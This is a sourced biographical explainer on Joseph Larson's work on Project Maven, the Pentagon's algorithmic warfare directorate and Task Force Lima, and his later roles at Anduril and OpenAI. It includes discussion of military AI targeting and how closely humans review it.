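# Joseph Larson's career: Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI office, Anduril and OpenAI

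## Who is Joseph Larson, and how did he come to work on military AI?

Joseph P. Larson III is an American lawyer, technology executive and Marine Corps Reserve intelligence officer who heads the government business of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. For most of the past decade he has moved between the Pentagon and companies that sell technology to it. He was deputy chief and later chief of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that first put AI into military intelligence work, starting with drone video. From June 2022 to February 2024 he was the first head of algorithmic warfare at the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Algorithmic warfare is the Pentagon's term for applying data, software and AI to military operations. He then returned to a former employer, the weapons maker Anduril, as senior vice president and chief of staff.

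Larson is vice president and head of government at OpenAI. He runs OpenAI for Government, which works with American and allied public bodies. OpenAI lists defence, intelligence, federal civilian, and state and local work among the division's missions. The Org's *Joseph Larson*, an entry in an online staff directory, gives his start date as July 2025. He still held the post on 21 July 2026, when Arkenstone Defense announced that he had joined its board as lead independent director, according to Intelligence Community News' *Arkenstone names Joseph Larson as lead independent board director*. (An independent director is a board member who is not part of the company's management.) ExecutiveBiz's *Joseph Larson Joins Arkenstone Defense’s Board as Lead Independent Director* describes Arkenstone as a Californian company that helps commercial firms meet the demands of selling to the US government,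 from payroll to personnel security and accreditation. News coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to report any change in his role at OpenAI.

Most of the dates in Larson's career come from short biographies, many of them written for events. The oldest, Stanford Law School's *Lieutenant Colonel Joseph P. Larson III, United States Marine Corps Reserve*, dates from his first period at Maven. The AI Conference's *Joe Larson* accompanied a talk he gave in 2023, while he was at the CDAO. Two more date from his time at OpenAI. One is from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the other, Potomac Officers Club's *Joseph Larson*, accompanies his appearances at a government-contracting forum. The exact date his CDAO job ended comes from a news report, Vincent (2023), *Joe Larson, Pentagon’s algorithmic warfare chief, resigning from CDAO*.

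| When | Post or degree | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2001 to now | Intelligence officer, Marine Corps Reserve; now a colonel | The Org; Potomac Officers Club |
| 2001 | B.A. in political science and history, University of San Diego | Stanford Law School; Potomac Officers Club |
| 2009 or 2010 | J.D. (the American law degree), Stanford Law School | The AI Conference (2009); Stanford Law School (2010) |
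| After law school, undated | Associate in antitrust and bankruptcy law, Sidley Austin | CSIS |
| Until 2016 | Strategist at a Silicon Valley software company, probably Palantir | Stanford Law School |
| 2016–2019 | Deputy chief of Project Maven, on active duty | The AI Conference |
| Undated, perhaps 2019 | Head of AI policy and strategy, Palantir | CSIS |
| Undated, probably 2019–2020 | Head of business operations, Tulco Labs | CSIS |
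| Undated, between 2019 and 2021 | Senior director, Anduril | CSIS |
| 2021–2022 | Chief of Project Maven, as a civilian | Potomac Officers Club |
| June 2022 to 1 February 2024 | Deputy chief digital and AI officer for algorithmic warfare, CDAO | CSIS; Vincent |
| 2024–2025 | Senior vice president and chief of staff, Anduril | Potomac Officers Club |
| July 2025 to now | Vice president and head of government, OpenAI | The Org |
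| July 2026 to now | Lead independent director, Arkenstone Defense | Intelligence Community News |

The timing of the undated jobs is inferred. Anduril started in 2017, when Larson was already on active duty, so his first job there must have come between his two periods at Maven. Tulco Labs was a private equity firm that tried to remake heavily regulated industries with machine learning, and it changed owners in 2020. The CSIS biography lists his private-sector jobs in reverse chronological order, which puts Tulco before Anduril.

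### From Iraq to Silicon Valley

Larson joined the Marine Corps Reserve the year he finished college. Less than two years later, in March 2003, the United States invaded Iraq, and Stanford Law School lists the invasion among his combat deployments. He later served in Iraq again, as well as in other theatres and with a counterterrorism task force. He was an intelligence officer, a job that involves collecting and interpreting information about an enemy so that a commander can act on it. He also worked as an information operations planner, which involves influencing or disrupting what an opponent knows and decides. Presumably before 2016, he returned to active duty in the Washington area to support the Marine Corps' intelligence and information work.

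Sources differ by one year on when he graduated. Stanford's date of 2010 is more likely to be right because Stanford awarded the degree, although the school may have printed what he sent. An American law degree normally takes three years, so he probably started at Stanford in 2006 or 2007. The biographies list no civilian employer before then.

At Sidley Austin, a large corporate law firm, Larson practised antitrust law (monopolies and mergers) and bankruptcy law, which had no obvious connection with defence. He then became a civilian strategist at what Stanford Law School calls "a venture-backed software company in Silicon Valley". He still held that job in 2016, when he returned to military duty, this time for the Pentagon office that oversees military intelligence. There he led a working group on AI whose recommendations went to the deputy secretary of defense, who turned the group into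 Project Maven.

None of the biographies explains why the office wanted him for this, and none mentions a technical degree or any work on AI before 2016. But he had inside experience of military intelligence and knew how a commercial software company works. Maven's founders needed both, because the programme's purpose was to get AI from companies to intelligence analysts.

### How a reservist moves between a company and the Pentagon

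Most American reservists have civilian careers and train part-time, traditionally one weekend a month and two weeks a year. Mobilisation puts them on full-time active duty for a set period, with military pay and under military command. It can be compulsory, but reservists also volunteer for particular openings, including Pentagon desk jobs that suit their civilian skills. It is not public whether Larson volunteered or was ordered to mobilise in 2016.

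The Uniformed Services Employment and Reemployment Rights Act of 1994 generally requires an employer to take back a returning reservist whose military absences from that employer total no more than five years, with some exceptions. Larson's first period at Maven lasted about three years, so he could have returned in 2019 to the company he had left.

The biographies differ on Larson's role at Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software became central to Maven. CSIS and The AI Conference list him as head of AI policy and strategy. The newer text from the Potomac Officers Club describes him as a "Deployment Strategist" working on defence, intelligence and cybersecurity. A deployment strategist at Palantir spends time with a customer, finding problems that the company's software could handle, while a head of policy deals with rules, governments and the company's public position.

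It is more likely that he held two jobs at Palantir, one before his first period at Maven and one after. In 2016 Palantir was still venture-backed and based in Silicon Valley, which fits Stanford's description of his employer, and the word "strategist" fits too. A job in charge of AI policy also makes more sense for someone who had just spent three years running a military AI programme than for a former bankruptcy lawyer. However, no biography lists Palantir twice, and if he returned in 2019, he must have fitted Palantir, Tulco Labs and Anduril into roughly two years. He may instead have had a single job at Palantir before 2016, which later biographies gave a grander or plainer title. Without dates from Larson or the company, we can't tell which explanation is right.

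Palantir began work on a display platform for Maven in 2018, when Larson was the programme's deputy chief. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Maven, Kraus (2026) attributes the decision to work with Palantir and others to Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the programme. Kraus does not mention Larson.

Larson returned to Maven in 2021 as a civilian. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, employed him as a "highly qualified expert". This is a temporary appointment, generally limited to five years, that lets the Defense Department hire outside specialists without the usual competition. The NGA then sent him to the Pentagon on detail, meaning that he remained its employee while working for another office. This is why MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes him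 as leading Maven at the NGA, while Vincent describes him as leading it in the Pentagon's intelligence office.

At the CDAO he joined the Senior Executive Service, the senior managers who run federal agencies just below the president's top appointees. Its members rank roughly with generals and admirals. Unlike a reservist, a civilian official who leaves for industry has no claim to his old job. Larson resigned from the CDAO, and Anduril rehired him.

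### The offices he worked for

Larson's Pentagon jobs all involved the same few offices, which passed parts of Maven among themselves. Maven began in 2017 in the first of these, the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence (later "intelligence and security"). The under secretary is the department's senior civilian responsible for intelligence and supervises its intelligence agencies. The office is part of the defense secretary's staff, so a project that starts there has access to the department's leaders but no large workforce of its own.

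The NGA, by contrast, is a full-sized intelligence agency. Its staff study pictures from satellites and aircraft and produce maps and reports for military commanders and policymakers. Software that finds vehicles or buildings in an image does part of their job, so the agency was well suited to run much of Maven.

The CDAO, the youngest of the three, has led the Defense Department's adoption of data and AI since 2022. That year, the Biden administration divided Maven. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the NGA took the imagery work, including the computer-vision models, while the CDAO paid for licences to the Maven Smart System and managed its text-based functions. The Palantir-built software shows commanders data, AI detections and possible targets on one screen. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that oversight of the software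 move entirely to the CDAO.

The office has changed since Larson left. According to CDAO's *Leadership*, its senior deputies are now part of the department's research and engineering branch and divide their work into warfighting, intelligence, enterprise and policy. Nobody listed there has Larson's old title.

### How far to trust the biographies

Potomac Officers Club's *Joe Larson*, an older page from his CDAO years, has the same text as The AI Conference's biography, including the 2009 law degree. Marine Corps University Foundation's *Mr. Joseph Larson III* matches the CSIS biography almost word for word. The organisers evidently printed what Larson or his employer supplied, so these pages repeat one account and don't corroborate each other.

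Copying also carries over outdated facts. The 2023 text lists twenty-one years in the Reserve. CSIS gives the same figure beside his OpenAI title, but he joined in July 2001 and had served at least twenty-four years by the time he held that title.

Newer biographies also omit information. The CSIS biography places Larson's work on joint all-domain command and control, the Pentagon's effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services, in his first job at Anduril, as senior director. The announcement of his Arkenstone appointment, which Intelligence Community News took from the company, places that work in his later post as chief of staff and omits the first job. Someone who read only the 2026 coverage would think he had worked at Anduril once. The Org, a staff directory, lists another Anduril title for him, senior vice president of national security operations, but it is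 weak evidence against several fuller accounts.

Trade press coverage is only a partial check. Executive Mosaic owns ExecutiveBiz and also promotes Potomac Officers Club events, so ExecutiveBiz's career summary is hardly independent of the club's biography. Vincent confirmed the resignation with the CDAO, but the praise for Larson's achievements in that article comes from the office's draft press release, and MeriTalk quotes the same statement.

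The biographies are probably right about which organisations he worked for, since a false claim about the Pentagon or OpenAI would be easy to expose. They are much less reliable on dates, and least reliable on what he did himself, because verbs such as "led" and "oversaw" describe what his job covered and leave his own contribution unclear.

The Potomac Officers Club says Larson led Project Maven from 2021 to 2022, but the CDAO gives the same post and years for Cameron Stanley, who is now its chief. According to Kraus, Cukor ran the programme until late 2021. Larson and Stanley may have held the job one after the other, but their biographies give only years, so it is unclear who came first or how long each stayed.

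## What was his part in Project Maven?

There is plenty of public material about Project Maven's work during Larson's two periods there, but much less about his own role, mostly because nearly every account centres on Drew Cukor, the project's first chief.

### What Maven's software did

American drones were filming far more video than anyone could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people staring at drone feeds all day and still missing a lot. Maven's founders wanted to help such analysts with computer vision, software that picks out objects in images.

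People first go through recorded footage and label each object of interest, for example by drawing a box around a truck and typing "truck". Engineers then use these labels to train a model. The model predicts what is in a picture, compares its prediction with the human label and adjusts its internal settings, repeating this over thousands of pictures until most of its predictions match. It then goes through new footage frame by frame and marks anything that resembles the labeled objects. An analyst decides what the marks mean, because the model can't determine, for example, whether a truck is carrying vegetables or a bomb.

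A 2017 Department of Defense news article said the immediate goal was to detect 38 classes of objects, picked mainly for the fight against the Islamic State. In DefenseScoop's *Amid a high-stakes transition, questions linger about Project Maven’s future management* (2022), Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who directed Maven, said later versions could tell adults from children and flag an adult carrying a weapon. After a roadside bomb, he said, the software could also trace a vehicle's movements over the previous 24 hours, which would have taken an analyst "forever".

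Getting good labels was a problem from the start, which mattered because a model learns the mistakes in its labels. Katrina Manson told the news site The Wire China that the team had access to several years of old drone video but couldn't use it with current systems. Volunteers from the armed services did the first labelling inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then hired a series of companies, with mixed results.

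### Did he co-found it in 2016?

Vincent writes that Larson "helped co-found" Maven in 2016. But Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up the team in a memo dated 26 April 2017, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017).

The working group mentioned in Larson's Stanford Law School biography explains the gap between the dates. He started on what became Maven in 2016, before Maven itself began in April 2017. He therefore can't have been its deputy chief for the whole of 2016 to 2019, although some of his biographies say he was.

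It is harder to say how much of the founding was Larson's. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from a Georgetown University think tank, gives most of the credit to Cukor. Cukor arrived at the Pentagon in 2016 and joined a group working on Work's strategy for keeping America's technological edge. He persuaded Work to focus the strategy on AI, and Work put him in charge of the new team. According to Bateman and Manson, starting with computer vision was also Cukor's idea.

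Work had asked for a demonstration before he approved anything. According to Kraus, a colleague of Cukor's went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever one specific object appeared, which impressed Work. Kraus doesn't name the colleague, and there is no good reason to assume it was Larson.

These accounts are compatible if Cukor supplied the idea and Larson ran the group that turned it into recommendations. The only source for Larson's role in that group is his own biography, but it appeared while he was serving in the office it describes, where colleagues would have noticed a false claim. "Co-founder" seems fair if it means he was one of several founders.

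### Deputy chief under Cukor

Larson was the deputy to Cukor, the chief who ran Maven from day to day. Shanahan was its director and public face. Manson, in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare [Book excerpt]*, writes that Cukor was so demanding that his name became a verb, meaning to pursue something intensely and for very long hours.

The excerpt doesn't mention Larson, and neither do Manson's long interview in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) or the one with The Wire China. This is only weak evidence that he did little, since Manson interviewed hundreds of people for the book and many speak anonymously. But the successes and failures of 2017 to 2019 should be attributed to the team, because nothing public ties a particular one to him.

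The team put AI into real use in Somalia by the end of 2017, as Work had wanted. Manson told Hendrix that they picked Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people, and that someone on the team already knew a commander there. The first version of the model processed each frame separately, so it might detect a truck in one frame and miss it in the next, which made the marks flicker on and off. It also marked far too much. The operators found it distracting and disconnected it.

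The team then sent someone who knew how to analyse drone video to work alongside the operators and adjust the display. One question was whether to mark an object with an outline or a solid blob, because a blob might hide a weapon on someone's shoulder. During a live raid, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had seen, and even sceptics on the team began to change their minds.

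Even so, Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections at this stage were wrong. That figure doesn't include objects the software missed.

In 2018 Maven reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, although many of the intended users were still reluctant to use it. Its models were also processing text, photographs, and footage from security cameras and blimps.

Maven also lost Google as a contractor that year. Cukor had wanted to work with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and then with its research group Google Brain, but he had to settle for the company's cloud business. Google was to supply detection models and a map display that Cukor imagined as a "Google Earth for war". When employees discovered the contract, many protested against doing any work on war. The company decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.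 It dropped that promise less than seven years later.

Google's models continued to support work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. A startup called Xnor.ai then maintained them until Apple bought the company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

The protesters had a better case than the Pentagon admitted at the time. Officials said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but Manson told The Wire China that some of the founders had targeting in mind from the start, although people avoided the word even in internal discussions for several years. Larson was deputy chief throughout the dispute, but none of these accounts records what he said or did about it.

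Cukor turned to Palantir for the display. Over about six months, Palantir developed a pilot in competition with other companies, and the pilot became the Maven Smart System. Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir. He denies it, and as Manson understands it, nobody ever upheld the complaint. The accusation did not concern Larson, who had probably worked for Palantir himself.

### His return as chief

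Larson left in 2019, and Maven changed a great deal while he was in industry. In 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, began testing the Maven Smart System for choosing targets. The corps and its contractors revised the software in 90-day cycles, each tied to a military exercise. Probasco calls Cukor and an artillery officer, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the essential figures in this work. By her account, the corps eventually needed only about 20 people to match the most efficient American targeting cell of the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Much of this system was already in place when Larson came back in 2021 on detail from the NGA.

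Larson took over Project Maven after Cukor left in late 2021. The CDAO also lists Cameron Stanley as chief for 2021–2022, which overlaps with Larson's tenure. DefenseScoop's *Cameron Stanley emerges as frontrunner to be next Pentagon CDAO* clarifies the order only slightly. It says Stanley joined the intelligence office in late 2021, first as the lead for Maven and then for AI development and oversight.

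According to his biographies, Larson was chief until he moved to the CDAO in June 2022. Stanley therefore most likely succeeded him and ran Maven from June until it was divided that autumn. This would also explain Stanley's next job, since the intelligence office was due to keep only an oversight role.

Stanley's biography casts some doubt on this, because it lists him as chief already in 2021. It may include his time as a deputy or acting chief, or the two men may have shared the work for a time. In any case, if Cukor's departure date is right, Larson was chief for well under a year.

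### Ukraine

Maven's most important test began during those months. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the 18th Airborne Corps sent people to Europe to help set up a targeting cell.

The companies that made the software had trained it mostly on pictures of deserts, and at first it couldn't recognise tanks or pick out objects in snow. It also couldn't tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so it was useless for judging whether a strike had succeeded. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. Scores began to recover after the Americans gathered new satellite pictures, including some of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and had the companies retrain their models, sometimes overnight.

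By May the corps was frequently sending the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest". Kraus explains that it used the phrase to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia directly. A package often contained a possible target's elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. With Maven's help, the corps passed on 70 targets on some days and 267 on its record day.

Larson was probably chief during the early failures, the retraining and the first regular deliveries. Kraus gives no dates for the big numbers, but mentions them after describing the arrival of HIMARS, the American rocket launchers that made it easier for Ukraine to hit the targets. The first launchers reached Ukraine in late June 2022, the month Larson moved to the CDAO, so at least the record day probably came after he had left. Even before he left, the corps chose what to send, while companies such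 as Microsoft and Amazon retrained the models. Larson led the programme that connected them, but his decisions in those months are not public.

### Was it right to field software that often failed?

Manson calls Cukor's push to use barely tested systems in live wars one of his most controversial decisions. Cukor argued that there was no other way to make the software work, because it would only improve on the battlefield and troops would only learn to use and trust it there.

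What happened in Somalia and Ukraine partly supports his argument. In each case the software failed, people in the field found out why, and the next version was better. But the argument has limits, because what the models learned in one place didn't carry over to the next. In the Philippines, where the background was mostly green, accuracy dropped to 30 percent or lower. A model that has to fail before it improves will be at its worst in the first days of a new war, when commanders may need it most and its mistakes could get people killed.

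Supporters reply that people make deadly mistakes too. One member of the team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The team lacked the data to know this. It struggled to measure its models' accuracy, partly because it had no figures for how well human analysts did the same job. Another member blamed Google's resistance for a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, saying that better AI would have prevented it. The military carried out that strike without Maven, and the claim can't be tested.

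The other worry is that human review becomes a formality. One officer described approving the software's suggestions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson told Hendrix that in 2023 and 2024 the military described a process with people at six points on the way to a decision. With the Maven Smart System, computers replaced people at three of these points, and at another the person only supervised.

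Commanders still made the final decision to strike. But Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than the "human in the loop" that military leaders often promise. CSIS reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. It is unclear whether a small staff can carefully check that many suggestions in a day, and outsiders can't find out because the military doesn't publish how long each review takes.

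None of these accounts describes Larson taking a side in the argument. But he was deputy to the man who argued for early use, and he later took over the programme built on it.

### Who got Maven afterwards

Larson was probably still chief when the break-up of Maven began. In April 2022 Vice Admiral Robert Sharp, the NGA's director, announced that his agency would take over Maven's imagery work. This work included the labelled data, the algorithms, the testing and "the platform", according to the defence news site Breaking Defense (2022). The NGA already employed Larson, but nothing public shows whether he helped to plan the transfer.

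The final arrangement divided Maven between the NGA and the CDAO. According to DefenseScoop, the NGA was to have its part by October 2022, the start of the 2023 fiscal year. The CDAO would hold its share only until other organisations were ready to take it, by fiscal 2025. The intelligence office would oversee the work but had not settled how. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks said in August that the CDAO had brought in people from "the Maven community". Larson had moved from Maven to the CDAO two months earlier.

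Shanahan thought the handover could decide whether the Pentagon ever used AI widely. He warned that if it failed, people might remember Maven as one more isolated project. In May 2023 the NGA's new director, Frank Whitworth, said his agency had been in charge for only a couple of months. In DefenseScoop's *NGA working with combatant commands to integrate ‘Maven’ AI capabilities into workflows* (2023), he said Maven had improved the accuracy of its target locations and would become a program of record by that autumn. A program of record has its own formal place in the Pentagon's budget.

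Feinberg later said that the Maven Smart System would become a program of record too, in an order dated 9 March 2026 that called for moving it to the CDAO within 30 days. Larson had been at OpenAI for about eight months by then. According to CSIS, Feinberg also told the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, to study whether to move the system permanently to a new office for joint all-domain command and control.

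## What did he do as the Pentagon's head of algorithmic warfare?

Larson started at the CDAO on 1 June 2022, just as the office was becoming fully operational. Hicks had built it by merging four organisations: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the office of the chief data officer and the team behind Advana, a data-analysis platform. Larson's boss was Craig Martell, who had run machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft. Martell reported to Hicks.

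Larson's responsibilities as head of the algorithmic warfare directorate included the AI and data teams at the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region, such as the Pacific, or for a function, such as transport. The CDAO's deputy head, Margaret Palmieri, called him "a big get". His appeal was clear, since Martell was an outsider and Larson had just run Maven, part of which was about to move to the CDAO.

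An organisation chart in a CDAO presentation to contractors lists algorithmic warfare as one of five directorates, along with acquisition, business analytics, digital services and policy. Joint command and control had a separate office. The algorithmic warfare directorate's best-documented work was on tools and guidance for other people's AI projects, not on weapons.

When Larson resigned, the Pentagon said he had led "the completion of major accomplishments", naming Alpha-1, Task Force Lima and Project Harbinger. "Completion" was a generous description, because Alpha-1 had not yet received its own funding, Task Force Lima was two months old, and Harbinger had begun years before the CDAO existed.

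### Alpha-1

Before a military office can use a model that recognises ships, it needs labelled pictures of ships, computers and a secure place to train the model, and a way to test it. The CDAO calls this groundwork AI scaffolding. Radha Plumb, who succeeded Martell, described it in CSIS's *AI Transformation at the DOD* (2024) as a development environment with enough computing power, labelled data, and the means to test a system and manage its risks.

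Alpha-1 was the CDAO's main programme for providing all this. Captain Xavier Lugo, a Navy logistics officer who ran a division in the directorate, described it in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024) as a portfolio of services rather than a single platform. Data labelling came first, because the CDAO had found a huge gap there. Maven had struggled with labelling in 2017, and other programmes had since tackled it separately. Some didn't own their labelled data or couldn't share it, and their tools often didn't work together.

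Under Alpha-1, these programmes could use a common labelling service. If one needed fewer labels than planned, the CDAO could give the spare capacity to another. No programme had to join, but those that did had to make their data available to the rest of the department and keep their systems compatible. The CDAO would not build the models, in line with Lugo's principle that whoever owns a problem should also own the solution.

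The labelling service's first customers were Harbinger, a Coast Guard project for detecting objects at sea, and Smart Sensor, which puts object-detection software aboard a Reaper drone. The Army's Project Linchpin, which provides AI tools to many Army programmes, then joined. Lugo said joining gave Linchpin a labelling service 18 months to two years ahead of its own schedule.

Martell (2024), in *Statement for the Record*, told Congress that the portfolio also included the CDAO's trials of five commercial platforms for developing AI and managing data. The CDAO was also investing in tools for testing the finished systems and in simulators, some for a single autonomous vehicle and some for a whole fleet on a mission. Part of this work was meant to support Replicator, the Pentagon's push to field large numbers of autonomous systems quickly.

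Smart Sensor is an example of what a customer was trying to do. The software runs on board a drone and picks out objects of interest, so the drone transmits less video and operators can keep track of a target when communications are poor. The team took it to the Pacific in the 2023 fiscal year, all of which fell within Larson's time at the CDAO. One aim was to retrain it rapidly for use over the sea, since it had been built for missions over land. Martell called the deployment "extremely useful" but acknowledged that some objectives needed more work, without saying which. Smart Sensor had also started at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so it can't be credited to Larson alone.

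Most of Alpha-1's growth came after he left. According to Lugo, the spending bill that Congress passed in March 2024 was the first to fund it. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*, a summary of the budget documents, lists $52.9 million for 2024, $53.3 million for 2025 and a request for $582.6 million for 2026. Defense One (2025) reported that the requested money would pay for services open to every military branch and agency, including data labelling and help with deploying models.

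The elevenfold increase is weak evidence that the idea worked, because the two budgets aren't really comparable. The 2026 request put a much wider range of work under the Alpha-1 heading, including purchases of commercial generative AI and a cloud network that supports operations in Ukraine. The public record mainly covers Alpha-1's customers and budget, and doesn't show whether those customers got better models than they would have built alone.

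### Project Harbinger

In its statement, the Pentagon credited Larson with "advanced machine learning algorithms for detecting acoustic energies". Acoustic energy here means underwater sound. Navies listen for submarines because cameras and radar are of little use underwater. The basic idea resembles Maven's, except that the labelled examples are sound recordings instead of video.

Harbinger began as part of Maven. The U.S. Navy's *NWDC Guest Speaker Series* (2020) reports that Captain John McGunnigle began leading it in August 2018. Larson was Maven's deputy chief at the time, so he probably knew the project long before it came under his directorate. But no public source describes what he did for it in either job.

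By March 2024 Harbinger was moving to the Navy, though the CDAO still provided its data labelling. It was still active a year later. HigherGov's *Project Harbinger* (2025), a contract notice, covers models for submarines, maritime patrol aircraft and undersea surveillance. Engineers were to develop the models in a secret-level Amazon cloud and install them where crews could use them. Part of the work was to be done in a computing environment set up under AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States.

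Harbinger outlived both Larson's tenure and his directorate, which suggests the Navy found it useful. Its models' detection performance is not public and, given the subject, probably won't be for a long time.

### Task Force Lima

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following summer Pentagon officials had decided they needed a common answer on whether the military should use generative AI and, if so, for what, with which safeguards, and how to buy it. Hicks ordered a task force to work this out and gave it 18 months because, as Lugo put it, the department might otherwise study the problem forever. The planners were thinking mostly of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, so they named the group Lima, the military code word for the letter L. They kept the name when they widened the group's scope to other generative AI.

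Hicks set out the group's job in a memo of 10 August 2023, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The group was to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" the use of generative AI across the department. It had to speed up promising projects, connect teams that were working separately, teach people to use the technology responsibly, and coordinate with industry, universities and other countries. It also had to consider what the Pentagon would need to change in areas such as training, staffing and policy.

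The best evidence of Larson's role in the task force is Hicks's memo, which assigned the lead to the CDAO and had it chair the group "through its Algorithmic Warfare Directorate". This made Larson the senior official responsible for the task force below Martell, but Lugo ran it. The CDAO (2023) introduced Lugo as mission commander on the day of the memo, and DefenseScoop's *CDAO, the Pentagon’s AI-accelerating office, undergoing restructuring before presidential transition* confirms that he led the group for as long as it existed. Lugo also dealt with Martell directly and often.

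One DefenseScoop article, *Task Force Lima spurs movement in the DOD to understand generative AI*, calls Larson the task force's "leader", which is fair only in the sense that the group was part of his directorate.

The same article, from September 2023, is the fullest public record of Larson's views while he held the job. It covers a panel at Google Cloud Next, a Google conference, where he described generative AI as a "technology that leaked from the laboratory". The Pentagon usually researches and tests a technology before deploying it, and the rapid spread of generative AI had disrupted that sequence. He was concerned that people would misapply, misuse or misunderstand it, and he called its benefits "unrealized and unproved".

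Larson then said the task force needed ways to measure how well models perform, and metrics and frameworks for responsible AI, with a strategy and guidance to go with them. It also needed infrastructure to manage data, and it had to identify where the technology would be most valuable.

Measurement was probably the hardest of these. People could check Maven's software by looking at whether there was a truck in the picture. Summaries of intelligence reports are harder to check, because two good ones can differ in every sentence and one with an invented fact may read just as well.

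He also asked technology companies for advice on their products and on how generative AI would affect the department as a whole. This made sense because the companies knew far more about the technology than the Pentagon did. But they also wanted to sell it, and he doesn't address that conflict of interest in his published remarks.

Larson gave another talk that year, a conversation with Brian Raymond, the head of the data company Unstructured. The AI Conference lists a video of it titled "The Pentagon's AI/ML Evolution", but no transcript or news report appears to be public.

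### What the task force did and found

Larson was in office for less than six of the task force's sixteen months. The group spent much of that time gathering information. Between 200 and 300 officials attended its first internal meeting, and more than 220 people from companies and universities registered for an industry day in late September 2023. DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima chief gives first look at DOD’s vision* (2023) reports that Lugo wanted their help with problems such as hallucinations, in which a model makes up information. He had not yet decided whether to recommend adopting the technology.

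The group also wrote interim guidance for the whole department. Its main points were that existing rules still applied, so nobody could paste restricted information into a public chatbot, and that a person remained accountable for anything written or decided with the help of AI. Lugo later said the guidance came out within 30 days of the task force's launch, but in the interview published on 27 September he still described it as forthcoming.

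Anyone in the department could suggest a use through an online portal. By March 2024, shortly after Larson left, the task force had collected about 230 suggestions from sources including junior enlisted personnel and Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. One suggestion was to help chaplains write sermons. Lugo saw no problem with using a public tool for that, but for more sensitive work he wanted models that the Pentagon could isolate on its own networks. He compared public tools to animals in the wild and the department's isolated systems to cages in a zoo. But people wanted the newest models, and those were public tools.

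That month, the military tested one such use in an experiment with several combatant commands. Some participants used a generative AI tool to help plan how to move supplies, while others did the same task without it. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the experiment, said generative AI was proving valuable for searching large amounts of open-source material and writing first drafts. He gave no scores, so it is hard to say how much the tool helped.

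Plumb announced the end of the task force on 11 December 2024, about two months before its time limit. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, the published summary of the final report, says the Pentagon should use generative AI, which Lugo had left an open question in 2023, and keep running pilot projects to learn where it works. The summary also says the Pentagon should generally buy commercial models and do its own research only where those fall short.

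The task force was less encouraging about the department's readiness. Even the most advanced pilot projects were short of computing power. The Pentagon lacked people who understood the technology, its buying procedures suited hardware better than software, and its security approvals were too slow. Hallucinations, security weaknesses and the difficulty of explaining models' output limited where commanders could safely use them.

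Compared with Larson's 2023 list, the results were mixed. The task force identified many uses, and the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which took over its work, began running pilots in the 15 areas the task force had chosen. CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists them, from operational planning and cyber operations to health records and legal analysis. But the final report still gave "limited test and evaluation techniques" as a reason for caution, so the measurement problem was far from solved. The necessary infrastructure was also still missing.

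Larson had been gone for ten months and models were changing quickly, so it would be unfair to blame him for this or give him much credit for the findings. His contribution was overseeing the start, when the group chose its questions and made its first contacts with industry.

### His resignation and what became of his job

News of Larson's resignation broke on 17 October 2023, three and a half months before it took effect. Neither Vincent nor MeriTalk gave a reason. The CDAO was only starting to search for a replacement.

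It is unclear who succeeded him, or whether anyone did permanently. Martell's resignation became public in March 2024, so the directorate's next leader would have arrived during a change at the top. That April, the directorate's chief strategy officer, Jinyoung Englund, discussed its plans in DefenseScoop's *Chief strategy officer spotlights CDAO’s near-term aims during period of transition* (2024). She said staff had been "on edge" since the previous autumn because they kept having to prepare for government shutdowns. Congress had now passed a budget, but they had less than half a year to spend the money. Some of the people the CDAO was supposed to help had told it they were confused about what it did. Plumb was reviewing whether the office had made the right commitments.

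Her reorganisation that December turned the directorate into "enterprise platform services", a division responsible for shared infrastructure and software, including Advana. The new name described much of its previous work more accurately, but the division had less standing. In an organisation chart from February 2025, the CDAO (2025) placed its head under a deputy for "scaled capabilities", whereas Larson had been a deputy himself.

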